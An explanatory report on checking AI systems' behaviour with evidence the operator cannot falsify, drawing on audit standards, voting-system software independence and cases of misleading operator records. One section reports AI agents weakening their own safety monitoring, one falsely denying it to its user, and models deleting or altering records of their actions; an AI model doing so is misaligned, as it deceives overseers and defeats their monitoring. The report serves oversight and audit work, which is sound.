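# Verifying how an AI system behaves without relying on its operator's own systems

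## What it means to verify without trusting the operator

External verification of an AI system means checking how it behaves using evidence that the organisation running it could not have falsified without someone noticing. This is necessary because that organisation usually controls the machines, produces the logs and runs the tests, so an outsider who wants to know what the system did last month has to ask the organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They add that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries.

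### The parties and the evidence

The *operator* is the organisation that runs the AI system and controls the machines it runs on. If a separate company built the model, that company is the *developer*. An *auditor*, such as a firm, a regulator or a researcher, checks claims about the system on behalf of others. The *relying party* acts on the auditor's conclusion, such as a regulator deciding whether to intervene, a customer deciding whether to buy, or a court. Computer security uses "relying party" in much the same way. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, which describes an architecture for checking remote devices, applies the term to anyone who depends on the validity of information about a device in order to act.

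*Operator-held evidence* means records that the operator made or merely stores, and could alter or withhold. Stored records count because even a genuine outside document can change while in the operator's files. *Release No. 2025-004* (2025), from PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, describes a new duty for financial auditors to evaluate the reliability of external electronic information that reaches them through the company, including how the company received and processed it. PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from internal company sources alone. An *outside confirmation* is such independent evidence, obtained directly from a third party that has its own record of the same event.

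A claim has *external verifiability* if an outsider can check it using evidence the operator could not falsify undetected. The term applies to each claim separately, so outsiders may be able to verify one of an operator's claims about a system but have to trust the operator on another.

### A bank and its three claims

Take an invented bank whose AI model decides 100,000 loan applications a year. The bank is the operator, and its regulator is one relying party. The bank makes three claims:

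1. The model that the auditor examined decides every application.
2. The log of decisions is complete.
3. The decisions follow the lending rules.

None of these claims can be checked as written. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim becomes auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The bank's third claim would have to specify which version of the lending rules applied, to which applications, between which dates, and what finding would count as a breach. Adding these details usually narrows a claim. In Zhao's example, a firm's statement that a person approves every external email becomes a claim about emails with attachments, sent in one month, under one version of one policy.

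### Why the source of the evidence matters

Suppose that 90% of operators comply with their rules, and that a compliant operator always gets a good report from its auditor. Let *f* be the chance that a non-compliant operator gets a good report as well. The chance that an operator with a good report really complies is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*f*)

If 900 of 1,000 operators comply, all 900 get good reports. When *f* is 0.9, 90 of the 100 non-compliant operators get them too, so a good report is correct 900 times in 990, or 91% of the time. Without the report, a relying party would already have estimated 90%. When *f* is 0.1, only 10 non-compliant operators get good reports, and a good report is correct 99% of the time. The gain is larger when compliance is rarer. If only half of operators comply, the same fall in *f* raises the figure from 53% to 91%.

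External verification works by lowering *f*. If the operator supplies all the evidence, a non-compliant operator can submit the same evidence a compliant one would, so *f* stays high however carefully the auditor reads it.

Zhao proves a version of this. Applied to the bank, the argument uses two possible years. In the first, the model decides 100,000 applications by the rules and the log holds 100,000 entries. In the second, the same happens, but an older model also improperly refuses 400 other applicants, and the bank leaves them out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any procedure that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both years. Since "supported" would be wrong for the second year and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures on the log do not help, because the bank signs the same entries in both years.

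The proof assumes that the audited party may omit events but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate. Under those assumptions, it also shows that one authenticated breach can contradict a claim that covers every decision, while supporting that claim requires records that would have exposed any breach.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the program that drives the agent writes the record of what the agent did. They altered 115 such records by removing, changing or adding one entry in each, then asked AI models to spot the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, the most balanced of these models, flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. On a different set, comparing each record with a ledger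 kept outside the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

If we treat an altered record as a non-compliant operator, *f* is 0.51 for the reader and about 0.03 for the ledger. Allowing for the unaltered records that the reader wrongly flagged, a good report is correct 94% of the time for the reader and 99.7% for the ledger. These figures are only illustrative, because the two sets of records differ, the researchers planted the alterations, and an operator can break rules without touching a record. Newer models may well catch more alterations, but Zhao's argument applies to them too, because a clean omission leaves nothing for a reader to notice.

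False alarms matter as well. Another reader in the study by Dai and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. By the same arithmetic, 97% of its good reports would be correct, a higher share than for Claude Sonnet 5, but 378 of the 900 honest operators would not get a good report.

### The precedent of software independence

Election officials faced this problem earlier, when many US jurisdictions bought touch-screen voting machines after 2002 that recorded and counted votes in software alone, with no paper record. If the count was wrong, nothing outside the machine could reveal it. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a criterion that rules out such machines. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result.

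Two years later, Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, applied the criterion through a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace all the voting software. If the adversary can then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. An optical scanner passes this test because voters fill in the paper ballots themselves and officials can count a sample by hand, while a paperless machine fails. Detection only has to be likely enough, not certain. Rivest also distinguished a stronger form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong result without rerunning the election.

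His maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system", and he rejected the alternatives. Proving complex software correct is practically impossible. Confirming that a machine runs the certified version does not rule out errors in that version. Running test votes on election day is weak against malicious code, because a voter could signal to the code whether it is running in a test or a real election.

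The US voluntary guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle on 10 February 2021 and extended it to hardware. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) later identified gaps in the original wording. Read literally, the wording allows a system that rejects every result, true or false, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. Whether a system satisfies the principle also depends on which audits people can afford and the law permits. Even when a system is verifiable, officials may never carry out the check, which leaves the election unverified. Similarly, if outsiders could check the bank's log but never do, the log does not change *f*.

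Most of this applies to AI if we replace "software" with "the operator's systems". The adversary now controls every machine and database the bank runs. If an auditor had only the bank's own log, the adversary could falsify all three claims without being detected. The auditor would try to find or create records that the adversary cannot tamper with, and check the decisions against them.

It is harder to find an equivalent of the paper ballot for an AI system. A ballot exists before the scanner reads it, the voter can check that it is right, and officials collect all the ballots in one place. A rejected borrower may have a letter, but the letter need not show which model made the decision, and nobody collects the letters, so someone has to deliberately create a second record, separate from the operator's.

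Elections also have a single correct count. Given the ballots and the counting rule, two honest counters should agree. The bank may have some rules that a clerk could recompute, such as a minimum income, and others that honest people interpret differently, such as a duty to treat applicants fairly. Rivest left the comparable problem in voting out of his definition of software independence. A machine that displays one candidate's name slightly brighter may sway voters, but software independence doesn't cover this, because there is no correct outcome until the voter has chosen. Much of what people want to know about AI systems also has no single correct answer. The systems keep changing too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

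### Four questions to put to a record

An auditor who has a record of the bank's decisions has to answer four separate questions, and answering one well does not answer the others.

| Question | How the bank's log could fail |
|---|---|
| Was the record true when made? | The software writes the audited model's name beside a decision that another model took. |
| Has anyone changed it since? | An employee deletes 50 refusals the week before the audit. |
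| Does it cover everything? | Telephone applications go through a second system that keeps no log. |
| Is the behaviour it shows acceptable? | An accurate and complete log shows refusals that break the lending rules. |

Operators often offer evidence that a record hasn't been changed as though it showed that the record was accurate in the first place. A tamper-evident log, in which any later edit leaves a trace, protects a record only once it has been written. Dai and colleagues added this protection to a coding agent's record, then made the program write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The protection reported the record as intact in all 28 runs.

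Records can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, produced records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, without any interference from the researchers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a service that fingerprinted the content of 3,413 public web addresses. The service had to exclude 82 of them because its readings might have been partial, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A fingerprint can be correct for the part of a page that was read without revealing that the rest is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

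*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial institution that proves mathematically that an approved model produced its credit risk scores, without revealing the model. The institution could keep submitting valid proofs about the approved model while using a different one to serve its customers. The paper calls this the deployment integrity gap, and closing it takes separate evidence about the running service.

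Judging whether the behaviour is acceptable requires a standard from outside the record. Zhao limits the verdict to whether the system followed a stated policy and treats legal compliance as a separate judgement. For example, an auditor might confirm that every loan decision followed version 4 of the bank's rules, and a court might still find those rules unlawful.

### Where the trust goes

Verification still requires trust in something other than the operator. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that their method "relocates" trust from the honesty of the audited company to the soundness of the cryptography and the link between the proof and the model. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the proof software. The IETF architecture describes a similar chain for hardware, in which the relying party trusts a verifier, and the verifier trusts the manufacturer whose chip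 signed the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the hardware and the outside witness (an independent party that holds fingerprints of a log) are uncompromised, and that the parties do not collude in ways the paper's grading leaves out.

Opinions differ on how much this achieves. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws (2026)* takes the optimistic view that regulators would need to trust only the integrity of the verification chain, though it concedes that false information can still enter at the start. *Closing the AI Trust Gap (2026)* points out that the industry can capture certification bodies too. Auditors may also still rely on the operator more than the word "auditor" suggests. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.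 Only the highest level would rule out material deception by the company, and neither of the top two is feasible yet.

Suppose a check misses 3% of non-compliant operators when everyone involved is honest, but the witness it depends on would cover for such an operator one time in ten. The formula then gives *f* as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 0.13, of which the witness accounts for 0.1. Even a perfect check would only lower *f* to 0.1. A more reliable witness could lower it further, as could a second witness with no ties to the first, provided that either could expose the operator alone.

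Elections can also reduce the trust they need by using audit software whose inputs and purpose are public. Jamroga and colleagues argue that relying on such software is justified because anyone who doubts it can write their own version from scratch. The bank's customers cannot do this because loan files are confidential, so someone has to check on their behalf.

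## How evidence held by the operator has misled regulators, courts and researchers

An operator's records can mislead if the operator withholds them, or if they were wrong when made, can be altered, or are incomplete. Five cases since 1999 together show all four faults, and some show more than one. Two of them, the British Post Office's accounts and Facebook's research data, do not concern AI systems, but the people who relied on those records were in the same position as an AI auditor today, because one company controlled both the system and the evidence about it.

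### Withheld from regulators: the Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. Cruise, whose majority owner was General Motors (GM), built and ran the car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its cameras recorded all of this, and Cruise controlled the recording.

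The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what happened next, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. An engineer described the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials. Cruise staff met the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), at 10:30 and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at 11:30. They planned to play a 45-second video with nine camera views and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection probably froze or blanked the video at important moments, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw only a shorter clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

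The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. City police, fire and transport officials had watched the full video that same afternoon without technical trouble and asked about it. Cruise gave the DMV a copy ten days after the first meeting, and on 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

DMV officials did not remember seeing the full video on 3 October, while Cruise employees insisted they had played it. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had played it or tried to, but a forensic review could not conclusively establish which video had been on the screen. An auditor who watches an operator's shared screen without taking a copy risks the same dispute.

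The Public Utilities Commission had a similar disagreement with Cruise. Kong (2023), a senior analyst at the commission, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that Cruise's representative phoned her on 3 October and told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. She said the caller did not mention the dragging or offer any video. Cruise maintained that the caller had offered the video, and Quinn Emanuel found some support for this in internal messages. The commission did not receive the full video until 19 October.

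NHTSA did have the full video on 3 October, but Cruise's written reports to the agency were incomplete. The law required them to describe events before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November. NHTSA discovered the omission by viewing the video. If it had not requested the video, it would have had nothing to compare the reports with.

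Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million. It paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that defers prosecution while Cruise meets certain conditions. Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

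Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and noted that Cruise had left the federal crash reports mainly to a paralegal. Its lawyers had unrestricted access to the company, collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but they interviewed none of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because the criminal charge concerned one written report and Cruise settled it by negotiation. But despite its access to Cruise's files, the firm reached a milder conclusion on intent than the one Cruise later accepted from a prosecutor.

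### Withheld from a court: Tesla's crash data

The Tesla case depended on a copy of the evidence that had stayed inside the car. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a dropped phone. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla developed the car and a customer drove it, but Tesla controlled the servers that received data from its cars after a crash.

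The plaintiffs said that the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data soon after the impact and then deleted its own copy, and that Tesla told them for years it could not find the data. A forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not believed the data existed. The company's trustworthiness came up several times at the trial, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

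In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on a page last updated on 9 July 2026. The Chamber argues that the verdict stretches product liability law and that the punitive award is excessive. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The verdict doesn't settle why the data went missing, because the jury was deciding who was liable for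 the crash, and the appeal could be decided on these arguments without settling it either.

The recovery was possible because the computer was in the car and outside Tesla's control. A bank's loan model runs on machines that the bank or its suppliers control, so a rejected applicant has no equivalent device for an expert to examine.

### Wrong when made, and alterable: Horizon

Horizon was the accounting system in British post office branches. Fujitsu, a technology company, built and supported it for the Post Office. When Horizon recorded less cash in a branch than there should have been, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The firm counts only 90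 convictions in the 11 years before that, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Anyone could have seen this rise from court records without access to Horizon, but nobody could tell from the rise alone whether Horizon was detecting more thefts or recording false shortfalls.

Computer Weekly recounts how 555 former subpostmasters challenged the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, in the High Court in 2018. In December 2019, the judge, Peter Fraser, found that software faults could create shortfalls in branch accounts, so some of the records were wrong when made. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. The evidence included Fujitsu's internal records of known errors and testimony from a former Fujitsu engineer.

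Remote access made even unaltered branch accounts weaker evidence. If Fujitsu could change a branch's figures unseen, a shortfall did not prove that the subpostmaster had caused it. To prove that, the prosecution also needed a record of every remote change, which the defendant had no way to produce.

A change in the law made the defendant's position worse. Until 2000, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed computer evidence in criminal trials only with proof that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that Parliament repealed this safeguard after the Post Office complained that prosecutions could fail on technicalities. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, a common law rule that the UK government (2025) summarised as "the computer is always right". The people best placed to provide such evidence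 were at Fujitsu and the Post Office.

Opinions differ on how much the presumption was to blame. The UK government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which prevented subpostmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. On that view, prosecutors could have prevented many convictions by disclosing the known faults, even under the presumption. But the repealed rule would have required the prosecution to show that the computer worked before using its output. Defendants cannot ask for error records they do not know exist, so a rule that puts the burden on the party holding the records protects defendants better.

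Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024, but reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the government called for evidence, asking among other things whether new rules should separate general digital material, such as text messages, from evidence generated by software. An AI system's account of its own decisions would fall into the second group. In March 2026 the presumption was still in force, and Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity" in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that, after peers proposed a formal amendment, the minister Lord Stockwood promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

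### Incomplete: Facebook's data for researchers

Facebook misled academics who were studying misinformation, though it said it did so unintentionally and it was not prosecuted. Through a research group named Social Science One, it gave them a dataset covering every web address that people had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. The dataset counted each address's views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by users' country, age, gender and political identity. Facebook compiled it from records that no one else held.

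Facebook gave misinformation researchers a dataset that left out about half of its US users, and they used it for two years. Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) relays a New York Times report that the dataset included only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when the dataset's figures did not match those in a report on popular content that Facebook had published in August 2021, as Feinberg reported in the *Independent*.

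A larger sample does not correct this kind of gap. Suppose the bank gives its auditor a file of loan decisions that omits the half of its 100,000 applicants who have no credit history. If the bank refuses 10% of the applicants in the file and 30% of the rest, the true refusal rate is 20%, but the auditor will calculate about 10% whether they read all 50,000 entries or a random 500. Each entry may be accurate and unaltered, so the auditor needs a separate count of applicants to notice that half are missing.

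Facebook blamed a technical error and told researchers that its data on users outside the United States were accurate, according to Engadget. Researchers had to take this largely on trust. The addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* reports that the research team accepted an invitation from Facebook's academic partnerships team to find out how the omission had affected their published study, so even this check relied on Facebook's cooperation.

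Giglietto's comparison had a weakness too, because Facebook had produced both sets of figures. It worked because the two sets differed, but a company that wanted to hide an omission could have applied the same filter to both.

### When the system itself threatens the record

In the cases so far, the danger came from the company that ran the system or from its supplier, but it can also come from the AI system itself. In October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, and that one of them then falsely told its user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI controlled the monitoring, but the agents had enough access to interfere with it.

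OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents running software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). In an earlier report, the company had found that some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

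OpenAI suggested that the October behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too persistent in pursuing a task, but had no explanation it found satisfactory. The motive makes little difference to someone relying on the record, because monitoring that an agent has weakened can miss events whether the agent meant to hide them or misread its instructions.

An honest operator can therefore pass on a false or incomplete record without knowing it. If the bank's model could affect its own log, the bank might sign the log in good faith and hand it to an auditor who had good reason to trust the bank. Dai and colleagues found that agents are usually designed so that the program driving the agent writes the only record of its actions, which increases this risk. An auditor has to check what the AI system can change, as well as what the operator's staff can. Questioning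 the agent can't replace this check, because an agent may answer falsely, as one of OpenAI's did.

The public knows about the October incidents only because OpenAI chose to report them, and its report is the main source for what happened. Earlier in 2026, however, researchers led by a group named the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026), and then promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. The edit history was useful because the agents had acted on a website that OpenAI did not run. Outsiders have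 no such record when agents act only inside their operator's network.

### Failures that nobody discovered

The wiki's edit history is unusual among these sources because it came from someone with no tie to the company. In the five main cases, the evidence that exposed the fault came from the operator, its supplier or its own software.

| Case | Fault in the record | What exposed it | Where that evidence originated |
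|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Withheld from some regulators; incomplete in written reports | The full video and word from another agency | Cruise's car |
| Tesla | Withheld, by the plaintiffs' account | Data recovered from the car | Tesla's software |
| Horizon | Wrong when made, alterable, and withheld from defendants | Error records and testimony in court | Fujitsu and a former employee |
| Facebook | Incomplete | A public report that did not match | Facebook |
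| OpenAI | Alterable by the system under audit | The company's disclosure | OpenAI |

Some of these exposures depended on luck. City officials had a working video connection, the plaintiffs' expert had access to the car's computer, and Facebook published a second set of figures without noticing that they conflicted with the first. Exposure could also take years. The DMV learned about the dragging within weeks, but researchers used Facebook's data for two years, and the High Court's findings on Horizon came two decades after the convictions began.

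These cases cannot be used to estimate how often operators' records mislead people, because they include only failures that someone discovered, such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the missing cash at Wirecard. Five known cases imply about ten in total if outsiders discover half of all such failures, but about 500 if they discover one in a hundred. Nothing in the cases indicates which figure is closer, and nobody has counted the operators whose records were sound. The cases therefore provide no estimate of *f*, the chance that a non-compliant operator gets a good report.

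Known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A death, a serious injury or hundreds of prosecutions brings in lawyers and investigators with the power to demand evidence. In the earlier example, the 400 applicants whom the bank improperly refused and left out of its log would each have seen only their own refusal. Unless someone outside the bank had collected their letters, nobody would have a second record to compare with the log, and the omission would probably never be discovered.

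## How financial auditors get evidence from outside the company

An auditor who wants to know whether a bank left 400 applicants out of its log needs a second record, held by someone else. Financial auditors routinely get such records, because most of what a company puts in its accounts also appears in someone else's. A company's bank records the company's cash as a debt, and its customers record its unpaid invoices as bills they owe. The auditor asks the other party for its figure and compares it with the company's.

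### Why outside evidence ranks higher

PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from an independent source rather than the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. It also considers the company's own records more reliable if the company's controls over them work. ISA 500, the international counterpart, ranks evidence similarly. *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, summarises ISA 500's ranking. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is in documentary form.

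Evidence from outside the company is more reliable because it is harder to fake. A company can forge an internal invoice by itself, but to fake a bank's reply to the auditor, it has to corrupt someone at the bank or intercept the correspondence, and either gives other people a chance to notice. Outside evidence therefore lowers *f*, the chance that a non-compliant operator gets a good report. Collecting more internal evidence barely changes *f*, because a company that can forge one invoice can forge more. The PCAOB warns that more evidence cannot make up for poor quality.

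A company can alter information it receives from a reliable outside source, so US auditors must evaluate electronic information that outsiders sent to the company. They must test whether the company modified the information, or test the company's controls over it. PCAOB (2025) applies this requirement to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Testing the controls still leaves the auditor relying on the company's systems, so it is safer to get the information directly from the outside source, such as a bank.

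The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, is revising ISA 500 and will take comments until 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The draft would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, not merely consider it. A summary by Australia's standards board, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. An auditor could ask that the loan log also be accurate, complete and authentic.

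### How a bank confirmation works

Suppose a company says it has $50 million in a bank account. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) and the FRC's version of ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, describe nearly the same procedure for checking the claim.

1. The auditor chooses which accounts to check, using what it knows about how the company manages its cash.
2. It chooses whom to ask. That person has to know about the account, and the auditor considers whether they have a reason to mislead.
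3. It writes the request, which can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because a clerk can agree to a stated figure without checking it, but fewer recipients may reply.
4. It checks the address. The FRC expects auditors to test some or all addresses before sending anything.
5. It sends the request straight to the bank, and the bank replies straight to the auditor. The bank may want the company's permission before answering, so the company can authorise the request but should not deliver it.
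6. It examines the reply for signs of interception, such as an unexpected return address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request. It may also telephone the bank to ask whether the reply is genuine.
7. It investigates any difference between the reply and the company's figure.

If nobody replies, the auditor asks again. A spoken answer counts as no reply. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to reply directly to the auditor, and treats the request as unanswered if nothing comes. When a request remains unanswered, the auditor looks for other evidence, for example by viewing the balance on the bank's own secure website. The FRC also suggests visiting the bank in person, and warns that an unexpectedly high or low number of replies may point to fraud.

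Auditors sometimes send negative confirmations, which ask the recipient to reply only if they disagree. These are weak evidence because silence could mean that the recipient agreed, ignored the letter or never received it. The PCAOB does not accept them as sufficient evidence by themselves, and the FRC bans them. An AI operator that invites complaints and treats silence as proof of good decisions relies on the same kind of evidence.

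The company's managers may refuse to let the auditor write to the bank, often because of a legal dispute. The FRC requires the auditor to seek evidence that their reason is valid, since the managers may be trying to hide a fraud. Auditors and banks can exchange messages through an electronic service. The PCAOB requires the auditor to check that the service's controls work, and forbids using the service if the company could override those controls, for instance through ownership or a contract.

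For cash, the PCAOB requires the auditor either to confirm the balance with the outside party or to look directly at that party's records. For money that customers owe, if experience suggests that they won't answer, the auditor can instead use documents that the company received from outsiders and passed on. Loan applicants are probably more like those customers than like a bank, because few of them have staff whose job is to answer auditors.

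### Where the chain broke in four frauds

McKesson & Robbins, a US drug company, reported more than $87 million in assets at the end of 1937, of which about $19 million did not exist. The fictitious assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and $75,000 in the bank. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in 1940, and its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) reprints them. The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. He and his brothers pretended to buy crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, store them in the suppliers' warehouses and sell them abroad.

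The auditors, Price Waterhouse, received confirmations of the stock by post at their own offices, according to a letter to members by the American Institute of Accountants (1939). But the suppliers were dummy firms, and one of Musica's brothers ran their offices and mailing addresses, so the confirmations did not come from an independent source.

The customers were real foreign firms that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so letters to a few of them would probably have exposed the fraud. The auditors discussed sending letters with the president, who asked them not to. The auditors considered the letters unnecessary, partly because another firm, which was also a dummy, had guaranteed the debts up to $900,000.

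The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. According to the SEC, the auditors spent about 97% of that time on parts of the company outside the fraud, which would leave roughly 600 hours for the units where it took place. Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could defeat a conspiracy led by the president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying. The SEC replied that checking every transaction would only have covered "a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious" documents. It thought the auditors should have found the overstatement by inspecting the inventory and writing to customers. By then, the accounting profession had made both steps normal practice.

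Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in an account at Bank of America in New York. The SEC's *Complaint* (2003) alleges that the account did not exist and that Bonlat's auditors had certified its 2002 financial statements based on a forged confirmation. The letter was on the bank's stationery, dated 6 March 2003, and listed three accounts, according to American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*. Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy* cites an Italian newspaper's report that the company had apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo.

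The confirmation process probably failed when the request was sent. The auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, prepared the request, but American Banker reported that it was unclear whether the auditor posted it or let the Parmalat unit do so. According to another press account, the auditor's letters went out through Parmalat's internal mail. In December 2003, after the forged March letter had gone unchallenged for nine months, the auditor asked the bank directly. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the letter was false. According to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, Parmalat dated the auditor's question and the bank's answer to the same day, 17 December.

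In 2012 Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, reported more than $220 million of customers' money in an account at U.S. Bank that held about $5 million. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, had rented a post office box and passed it off as the bank's address. He collected the auditors' confirmation requests there, filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted them back. Auditors could send and receive every letter themselves and still be deceived, because the address they wrote to was his. The fraud collapsed in July 2012, when the industry's self-regulator, the National Futures Association, moved to electronic confirmations that went to the bank by a route he did not control.

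Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in escrow accounts managed by a trustee in Asia. For several years its auditor, EY, reportedly relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard without getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. Wirecard later said the money was at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said the documents showing the accounts were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency later that month.

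In all four frauds, the company or someone working with it controlled a step that the auditor expected an independent outsider to control. A confirmation that passes through such a step is operator-held evidence, even if it carries an outsider's letterhead. An AI operator can create the same weakness without forging anything, by forwarding its cloud provider's usage report or by choosing which customers the auditor interviews.

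### Two directions of testing

Even a perfect confirmation covers only the items the auditor asks about. The PCAOB distinguishes existence or occurrence, the claim that recorded transactions happened, from completeness, the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. To test the first, an auditor starts with the recorded transactions and looks for evidence that they happened, while testing completeness means starting with evidence of transactions and checking that they were recorded.

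To check that ledger entries are real, the auditor picks some and looks for outside evidence of them. At McKesson, this would have meant picking recorded sales and asking the customers about them. This method can't find an unrecorded debt, because the debt isn't in the ledger to be picked. To check for missing entries, the auditor therefore starts with outside documents, such as suppliers' invoices, and looks for them in the ledger.

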